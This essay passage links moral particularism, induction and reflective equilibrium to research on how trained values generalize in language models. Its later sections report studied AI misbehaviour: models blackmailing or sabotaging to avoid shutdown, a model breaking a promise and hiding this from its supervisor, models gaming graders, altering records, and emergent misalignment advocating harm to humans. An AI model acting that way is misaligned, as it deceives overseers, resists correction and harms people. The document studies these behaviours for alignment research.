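The drug example is poor support for the claim that no general rule exists. Suppose that without the drug, red things look red 95% of the time and blue things look red 5% of the time. Looking red then multiplies the odds in favour of red by 19. With the drug, the percentages swap, and looking red divides the odds by 19. Looking red now counts against being red, but Bayes' rule covers both cases. Moral principles can depend on context in the same way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism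 and Moral Generalism* (2016), Kant arguably held that someone's happiness counts in favour of an action only if the moral law permits that happiness and the means to it. Dancy replies that if reasons vary like this, any principles that fit them would be "cosmic accidents". That may be too strong, since nobody regards Bayes' rule as an accident, but no one has shown that ethics has a rule of comparable power.

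### How short a learnable pattern has to be

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith (2000) replied to the particularists in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*. They describe someone who learns that an action broke a promise and judges it wrong. She then learns that it saved a life, and judges it right. When she learns that many more people died because of it, she judges it wrong again. Particularists can accept all of this, but they have to explain how she learned to judge this way. Tsu (2012) sets out this difficulty and tries to answer it in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*.

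Moral words apply because of how things are, so two actions that are alike in every other respect can't differ in rightness. People learn the word "right" from a limited number of examples, and then apply it to new cases with a fair amount of agreement. If right actions had nothing in common except being right, the examples would be no guide to new cases, and it would be incredible that people managed this. Jackson, Pettit and Smith conclude that there must be a pattern, though they allow that it may be enormously complicated, with a long series of "or"s, and that perhaps nobody can state it.

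The counting behind the no-free-lunch theorems supports the claim that moral standards have a pattern. Suppose 20 yes-or-no features describe any action. Then there are about a million kinds of action, and 2 to the power of about a million ways to sort them into right and wrong. If all these ways are equally likely, someone who has seen ten thousand examples will do no better than a coin toss on a kind of action she hasn't seen. People do much better than that by the standards of their community, so those standards must have some pattern.

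Tsu answers that people can use a concept without grasping anything that all its cases share. Psychologists have found that people recognize a robin as a bird faster than a penguin, which suggests that they compare new cases with typical ones. People also reason with defaults, such as "birds fly", which they drop on hearing that the bird is a penguin. And they consistently call two quite different minerals "jade". These are good objections to the claim that all cases of a concept share a property, but they don't refute the claim that the cases follow a learnable pattern, because closeness to a typical case is a pattern, as is a list of defaults with exceptions.

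How short the pattern must be is a separate question. Tsu reports the philosopher Jay Garfield's view that it would have to be short and clear enough for people to learn, and notes that nobody has produced a convincing one even for the word "game". In learning theory, ten thousand right-or-wrong labels can distinguish at most 2^10,000 rules, so they can supply at most 10,000 bits of the pattern, about 1% of what a full table of the million kinds of action would need. The Occam bound is stricter. With ten thousand independent examples, it guarantees (with 95% confidence) that a rule's true error is within ten percentage points of its training error only if the rule is shorter than about 280 bits. That is 35 characters of ordinary text, the length of "maximize everyone's total happiness".

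People can learn longer rules than the bound guarantees. More importantly, a rule's length in bits is measured in the learner's own code. A child comes to moral education with human emotions, and she picks up a culture along with the examples. John McDowell, whose work inspired many particularists, thinks that people can apply a moral word to the right actions only if they share a way of life with others who use it. Tsu gives the example of a grown man who puts on colourful clothes and dances for his aged parents. A Chinese observer sees filial piety, while a foreigner may watch many such performances without understanding why the term applies. The pattern may have a short description in the Chinese observer's code and a very long one in the foreigner's.

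Jackson, Pettit and Smith therefore show that a learner with the right starting point can acquire moral concepts from limited experience. That is close to what a simple learner needs, but it doesn't establish that a compact principle underlies those concepts. A list of twenty kinds of reason, each with ten conditions that can cancel or reverse it, would have only 200 entries, so it would be easy to learn even though it would be nothing like Kant's universal law.

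### Reflective equilibrium as curve fitting

Most philosophers who look for moral principles go back and forth between principles and judgments about cases, revising both until the two agree. John Rawls made this method famous in ethics under the name *reflective equilibrium*. But Goodman had proposed it earlier as a way to justify rules of inference, including inductive ones (Beisbart and Brun 2024, *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?*).

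Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equlibrium Precise*, built a formal model of the method. A person has a set of commitments (the sentences she accepts) and a theory made up of principles. The model scores the two together:

score = 0.35 × account + 0.55 × systematicity + 0.1 × faithfulness

*Account* measures how closely the theory's consequences match her current commitments. *Systematicity* is high when few principles have many consequences. *Faithfulness* falls when she gives up commitments she started with. A computer alternately picks the best theory for the current commitments and the best commitments for the current theory, and stops when neither changes.

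The first two terms resemble the two parts of a description in MDL, where a statistician balances how well a curve fits the data against the length of the curve's description. The third term has no counterpart in MDL because the statistician adjusts only the curve, not the data points. In reflective equilibrium, a person may also revise the judgments that serve as data points, but incurs a penalty for doing so.

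In one of the model's examples, someone starts with five commitments, A to E. Principle P implies A, B and C but contradicts D. Principle Q implies C, D and E but contradicts B. She can adopt P alone, reverse her view of D and drop E, for a score of about 0.99. Adopting Q alone, reversing B and dropping A scores exactly the same, so the model picks one at random. If she keeps all five commitments, a theory that implies them all needs five principles, and the score is only 0.82.

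These results depend on the weights. By the model's definitions, the list of five principles beats P alone if faithfulness has more than four times the weight of systematicity. Ross would presumably put a high weight on faithfulness and a utilitarian a low one. Beisbart and colleagues leave open how to set the weights and suggest keeping predicates like "grue" out of the model by choosing its sentences carefully in advance. Reflective equilibrium, like induction, thus requires choosing a penalty for complexity and a vocabulary.

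The two methods differ in where new data come from. A scientist who throws away an awkward measurement may get the same reading tomorrow. Someone who gives up an awkward moral judgment then tests her theory against more of her own judgments, which the theory may already have influenced. Other people's judgments provide some check, but Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) found in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* that even when every member of a simulated community reaches an equilibrium, the community rarely settles on just a few equilibria.

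### Four combinations

The parity argument doesn't settle whether either subject has a core, which leaves four positions to consider. Few people have defended any of them in exactly these terms, because most have written about only one of the two subjects.

Harsanyi comes close to believing that moral and inductive judgment both have a core. He used expected utility as a general theory of rational choice, and thought his theorem made utilitarianism part of it. Christine Korsgaard argues that anyone who acts for reasons is already committed to Kant's principle, which would give ethics a core that every rational agent shares, but she offers no rule of induction. More recently, Ngo has wanted to treat ethics like physics, which also suggests a view like Harsanyi's but doesn't commit him to a single principle.

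Dancy and Norton together represent the view that neither moral nor inductive judgment has a simple core. Dancy argues that reasons for action shift with context, and he extends this claim to reasons for belief. Norton's material theory of induction is the scientific counterpart of Dancy's particularism. Putnam held a similar view, since he thought no algorithm could replace judgment in choosing theories and denied that this made either science or ethics irrational.

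Yudkowsky and Soares hold that reasoning has a simple core and morality does not. Hutter's AIXI similarly defines ideal prediction but leaves the reward unspecified. Cowie's defence of a difference between the two subjects fits this view, but it concerns whether normative facts exist and does not require rules of induction to be short. The parity argument threatens the view only if supporters of the view rely on the open choice of goals. They can rely instead on the difference in feedback, as they do when they claim that reality corrects false beliefs.

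The rarest view is that ethics has a simple core but induction does not. John Stuart Mill held half of it, since he based morality on the single principle of utility. In *A System of Logic* (1843) he also asked why one instance is enough for some inductions while thousands are too few for others, which is the puzzle that Norton's theory addresses. But Mill thought that all induction assumes the uniformity of nature, so he doesn't fully hold this view. The view is consistent. A utilitarian doctor who accepted Norton's theory would have one goal, to relieve as much suffering as she can, but would need thousands of separate facts about drugs and diseases to predict which treatment will do it.

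## How far trained values generalize in language models

Yudkowsky and Soares expect good behaviour to break down in situations far from an AI system's training. Researchers can test part of this by training a language model on conduct in one kind of situation and observing what it does in others. They need to interpret the results carefully, because a model that knows a norm may not judge cases by it or act on it. For example, a model may be able to state the rule against blackmail and identify a threatening email among ordinary ones, but still send such an email when someone is about to shut it down.

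### Insecure code

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found that training a language model to behave badly on one narrow task can make it behave badly on unrelated ones. They *fine-tuned* OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means that they trained the finished model further on a small dataset, in this case 6,000 requests for Python code paired with answers that contained security flaws. Afterwards the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, compared with 0% for the original model, according to a summary that Nature Asia (2026) published when the study appeared in *Nature*. Some answers recommended that AI enslave humanity. Betley and colleagues called the effect *emergent misalignment*.

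Their controls are the most informative part. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that the effect did not arise from fine-tuning on secure code, or on insecure code presented as educational. So neither fine-tuning on code nor writing flawed code is enough to cause it. A flawed program helps a student learning about security, but it can harm someone who just wants working software. The fine-tuned models' behaviour depended on something like this difference, although nobody had labelled it for them.

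Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the effect and extended it to other subjects in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned models on correct, subtly wrong or obviously wrong answers in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. They tested each model on 44 questions, and counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed malicious intent towards people or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Every dataset of wrong answers caused broad misalignment, and the datasets of correct answers did not. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) gives the example of a model trained on bad advice about cars, which listed robbing a bank first when a user asked for ten quick ways to make money.

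Complete answers carry a lot of information about who would write them, so these models might just have been copying a malicious author. Wang and colleagues therefore also tried *reinforcement learning*, in which a grader scores the model's own answers and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. A single score per answer carries far less information, but rewarding wrong answers still produced broad misalignment. They take this as a sign that general misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it.

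Not all bad behaviour spreads like this. Models that learned to cheat on programming tests scored 0% on the same 44 questions, though they scored higher on most measures of deception and of sabotaging human oversight. Fine-tuning on people's real mistakes, such as wrong solutions to maths problems, made the ordinary GPT-4o noticeably misaligned only when it also made the model incoherent.

### Characters inside the model

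To find out what changed, Wang and colleagues looked at the model's *activations*, the lists of numbers that its layers produce as it processes text. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that breaks these lists into many components, only a few of which are active at a time. Each component corresponds to a direction, so researchers can strengthen or weaken it by adding that direction to the activations or subtracting it from them while the model runs.

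The team selected the 1,000 components, out of 2.1 million, whose activity had risen most in the misaligned models, and tested what each one did. Ten had an especially strong effect. The strongest, which the team named the "toxic persona", responds to the speech of morally dubious characters in ordinary text. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed such answers. The increase in its activity also perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones.

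According to Wang and colleagues, Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and others used a simpler method to find a shared direction, averaging the difference between one misaligned model's activations on misaligned and aligned answers. Adding this direction to an aligned model made it misaligned, and removing it from many different misaligned models made them more aligned.

Members of the same group also asked why a model trained on bad medical advice doesn't just become harmful about medicine and stay decent about everything else. Their post *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* found that a generally misaligned solution consistently reaches a lower loss on the narrow data, as *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* recounts.

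Code lengths suggest why the general solution might be easier to learn. Suppose "be harmful" takes 50 bits in the model's own code, because the model already has a direction for it. "Be harmful about medicine and decent otherwise" takes those 50 bits plus whatever it takes to write the condition. If all the training examples are medical, the condition never improves a prediction, so a learner that favours short descriptions will leave it out. (This explains why the general solution should be simpler, but not why it fits the data better.)

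All this is good evidence that language models compactly represent something about good and bad conduct, but it is less clear that they represent a moral principle. Several of the ten components concern sarcasm and satire, and different datasets activated different mixtures of the ten and led to different kinds of misbehaviour. In later work, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* looked for the component whose activity had *fallen* most. Strengthening it brought misalignment below 1% in every misaligned model. This component responds most strongly to instructional and explanatory web pages, and the researchers thought it resembled ChatGPT's usual tone, which is different from a moral principle.

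The models seem to have learned many different characters. OpenAI suggests predicting how training will generalize by asking "What sort of person would excel at the task we're training on" and how that person would behave elsewhere. A novelist can write a convincing villain without a theory of ethics because she has met and read about many unpleasant people. A language model has read far more than she has, so it may need only a few bits of information to identify a character whose full description would be very long.

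A compact representation of character also doesn't make a model more likely to learn the good character than the bad one. If conduct varies along a direction, reversing the sign takes about one bit. Wang and colleagues found that misaligned models were easy to move back. When they took a model trained on 6,000 insecure code answers and trained it on about 120 secure ones, almost no misaligned answers remained. A similar amount of correct health advice also removed most of the general misalignment, cutting the rate of misaligned answers to 0.5%, but that model still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code.

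### Good conduct spreads too

Training on 6,000 bad answers can make a model broadly worse. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether some well-chosen good examples could have the opposite effect. They wrote conversations that call for traits such as truthfulness, fairness and caution about risks, and used them for 5% of a model's reinforcement learning. A comparison model had the same amount of training without them. The first model did better on 44 of 53 evaluations built independently of this dataset, and its scores across all 53 were 9.1 percentage points higher on average. Thirty of the improvements were statistically significant, and three scores were significantly worse.

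A stricter version used only conversations about health. The resulting model improved on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health. On one evaluation, with programming problems that can be passed only by cheating, its score for not cheating rose from 14% to 40%. When the team kept the original conversations on many subjects but rewarded ordinary helpfulness instead of the traits, none of the ten scores they compared improved significantly, so the gains depended on the reward and not just on the subject matter.

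This is direct evidence against a strong form of the claim that capabilities generalize and values don't. Trained conduct, whether good or bad, does carry over to tasks unlike those in training. It also seems to resist some pressure. When Jagadeesh and colleagues fine-tuned models to give bad medical advice, scores on a general test of misalignment fell by 0.36 for a model without any reinforcement learning, but by only 0.08 for the model trained on good traits. However, they note that any kind of reinforcement learning might have made the second model harder to change.

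The evidence for one underlying trait is weaker. Across OpenAI's models, from o3 to GPT-5.5, the average correlation between scores on different alignment evaluations was only about 0.11. The first principal component captured 28% of the variation, compared with 15% to 21% in shuffled data. By contrast, *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, by Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, describes safety benchmarks as heavily correlated and partly duplicates of one another. The strength of the correlation probably depends on which tests and models are included. Either way, the health experiment is more convincing evidence than correlated scores.

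### What the grader wants

The models in these experiments may have learned to be honest, or they may have learned that graders reward honesty. Both lead to the same behaviour as long as graders do reward honesty. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI, 2026) separates the two by changing what a model believes about its grader and checking whether its behaviour changes too.

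Researchers fine-tuned copies of a language model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, memos and training manuals. One copy learned from them that OpenAI's automatic grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while the company's leadership wants honesty. Another copy learned the reverse. The documents never showed an AI system acting on this information, so the models had no examples of such behaviour to imitate.

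The team had to give the grader and the users conflicting preferences. In early trials it had described only one party's preference, and models often inferred that everyone else shared it, so a model that did what the grader wanted might have been trying to please its users.

Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool and was given a programming task that it could complete only with that tool. The researchers tested an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3, both from a training run that aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. The table shows how often each version broke its promise.

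| Version of o3 | Told that the grader rewards finishing | Told that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The belief that the grader rewards finishing multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 in the early version and about 68 in the late one. A second test, in which a model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies a report, showed the same pattern.

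In one transcript, the late version recalled that OpenAI's leadership treats any broken commitment as a serious failure. It then reasoned that graders usually check whether the code passes its tests. It made the promise, broke it, and didn't tell the supervisor. This shows that a model can recall a norm, recognize that it applies to its own case, and act against it. Højmark and colleagues chose this transcript because it was striking, so it doesn't show how often models reason this way.

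The same trend appeared in choices of pure style. The team used documents to give the models beliefs about which style the grader preferred and which another party preferred, such as single or double quotation marks in code. The average preference for the grader's style rose across four versions of o3 from different stages of training. The results changed much less when the documents contrasted the preferences of users and the company's leadership and didn't mention the grader, so the later versions hadn't simply become more responsive to documents in general.

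The researchers tested the method on models they had trained to please one party. It identified the right party in most cases, but a model trained to please users still favoured the grader on three of four tests. The evidence about o3 also comes from a single training run, and fine-tuning on invented documents could have side effects. Even so, the result is troubling for anyone who hopes more training will bring a model's goals closer to what its developers intend. The late version kept its promises 91% of the time when it believed honesty would be rewarded, and a developer who saw only that figure would have thought it fairly trustworthy.

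### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

Developers usually hope that a wider range of training tasks will make good behaviour more general. *Physics of RL*, an essay that analyses a mathematical toy model, predicts that a wider range will also make reward-seeking more likely.

A simple calculation, which isn't from the essay, shows how this could happen. Suppose each training environment has a local trick that earns reward only there, while a general strategy of working out what the grader rewards earns reward in every environment. Each rewarded step multiplies a strategy's weight by 1.01, and the general strategy starts with a thousandth of each local trick's weight. After 1,000 steps in one environment, the general strategy and the local trick have grown equally, so the odds are still 1,000 to 1 against the general strategy. If the 1,000 steps are split evenly over ten environments,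 each local trick grows in only 100 of them, while the general strategy grows in all 1,000. The extra 900 steps multiply its weight relative to each trick by about 7,700, so it ends up ahead of each one by nearly 8 to 1.

Likewise, in the toy model of *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking can start out less probable and still dominate by the end if training is made varied enough.

This is close to Soares's idea that training on many tasks pulls a learner towards whatever works in all of them, except that here the pull affects the system's aims as well as its reasoning. A commenter on *Physics of RL* pointed out that arithmetic also works across environments and isn't reward-seeking. The commenter is right, so the theory predicts how widely a successful strategy will apply, but not what the strategy will be. Honesty, for example, would spread as well as reward-seeking if every grader reliably rewarded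 it.

But real graders make mistakes. If honesty earns reward in 99% of steps and pleasing the grader earns it in all of them, then after 100,000 steps honesty has missed 1,000 multiplications and is behind by a factor of about 21,000. The same problem arises with raters who approve of a bad answer 1% of the time. The calculation assumes that the model always guesses correctly what the grader wants and that guessing has no drawback, which makes reward-seeking look stronger than it probably is.

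Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* treats reward-seeking as one of a family of motives that training would favour about equally, and argues that good motives can do almost as well. *Inoculation prompting* may help. In this technique, developers give the model instructions during training that allow the behaviour the grader happens to reward, so the model isn't disobeying them when it exploits a flaw in the grader. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* examines "rich-get-richer" effects, in which the dispositions a model has before reinforcement learning influence which ones training strengthens. If these effects occur, what developers teach a model before that stage could have a large effect on its final dispositions.

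### Teaching the reasons

Some of the most encouraging results come from teaching models why an action is right. In one family of tests, an AI agent working for a fictional company learns that it will be shut down and can prevent this by blackmailing an employee. In others, it can sabotage a rival's research or frame someone for a crime. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 took actions like these in 22% of trials.

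They first trained it on about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI assistant turns down a similar temptation. This lowered the rate only to 15%, even though every example showed the correct action in a situation much like the test. They then generated new transcripts in which the assistant more often discussed its ethical reasons for refusing. The best of these datasets lowered the rate to about 3%, and a larger one lowered it to about 1%.

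Kutasov and colleagues next trained on conversations less like the test, in which a *user* faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice. The assistant has no tools in these conversations and faces no shutdown. Training on them still lowered the rate to about 1%, with roughly a twenty-eighth as much text as the larger dataset of temptations. Training a model to judge other people's situations had changed how it acted in its own. The result depended heavily on the quality of the advice. The rate was 19% when the team skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to follow Anthropic's constitution, a document describing the character and values Claude should have.

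Training Claude Sonnet 4.5 on artificial temptations like those in the blackmail test generalized poorly. The model almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations far from that training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on such temptations. The blackmail test alone would not have revealed this problem.

Training on knowledge alone also had some effect. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AI characters, and its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. But the model's answers differed depending on whether someone asked what Claude thinks or what "you" think. It had learned what Claude is supposed to value but had not fully adopted those values.

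### The same examples, different values

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) suggest that the reasons a model learns for its preferences can affect how those preferences generalize. They fine-tuned two copies of a small language model on identical conversations in which an assistant states its tastes in cheese, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. Beforehand, they had trained one copy on documents that attributed these tastes to a preference for affordable things, and the other on documents that attributed them to a fondness for American culture. After fine-tuning, the first copy preferred cheaper items in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

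The cream cheese examples, like emeralds observed before Goodman's date, fit more than one generalization, and the documents acted as a prior over them. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that a learner can't get the "normative assumptions" it needs from behaviour and simplicity alone. This result suggests that people can supply those assumptions by writing them down and giving them to the model before the examples of behaviour.

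The method also worked on the shutdown tests. Li, Wichers and colleagues wrote a set of principles about self-preservation, trained two models on documents discussing those principles, and then fine-tuned the models on short conversations that follow them. The rate of harmful actions fell from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in the other. Fine-tuning on conversations that included the assistant's reasoning, but without the documents, left the rates at 48% and 14%. Training on the documents alone was far less effective than combining them with the conversations, so knowing the principles was not enough to make the models act on them. But with much more fine-tuning data, training on reasoning alone worked almost as well as the combination in the second model.

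Another comparison bears on whether values need a compact principle. The researchers expanded five rules into two versions of equal length. One explained the values behind each rule, and the other added many detailed subrules. Both generalized better than the bare rules, but explanations did more to stop models from twisting a rule to justify harm. One of the two models did this 20% of the time with the bare rules, 12% with the subrules and 2% with the explanations. This is modest support for the idea that principles generalize better than lists, though the longer list's improvement over the bare rules also fits Ross's view.

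None of these studies shows that the models would keep behaving well in every situation. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating. After the blackmail results had improved, Anthropic published new case studies from other simulated workplaces, in which AI agents altered records, hid a change to a program and mislabelled a transcript. Good scores on any of these tests also can't rule out a model that optimizes only for its graders' approval, because, as Højmark and colleagues describe, such a model will do well on an alignment test whenever it can detect what the test rewards.

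### Judgment without an answer key

Training on advice and principles works only if someone can recognise good advice. Many questions have no proof checker, and no experiment would settle them soon. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested how well models judge one such question, the quality of AI safety research proposals. This requires research taste rather than moral judgment, but in both cases nobody can look up the right answer.

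Their benchmark, TASTE, consists of 92 pairs of proposals, and a model has to choose the proposal in each pair that experienced researchers preferred. The researchers discussed their disagreements and could then revise their scores, and the benchmark includes only judgments in which they reported strong confidence. Baig and colleagues estimate that human experts would still match these labels only 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched about 55 of the 92 labels (60%). Random guessing would do at least that well about once in 25 attempts.

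Baig and colleagues built the benchmark because automating safety research would mean training models to do well at tasks that are hard to verify, such as proposing and evaluating research ideas.

With only 92 pairs, the scores are imprecise, and the labels record the preferences of one group of researchers, who may be wrong. Still, the result fits the view that feedback matters more than subject matter. Research proposals contain predictions, so judging them is a matter of reasoning, where Soares expects reality to correct mistakes. But the correction may take years and may never reach the model. If nobody could tell a model during training when it was wrong, it can lack good judgment about facts just as it can about values.
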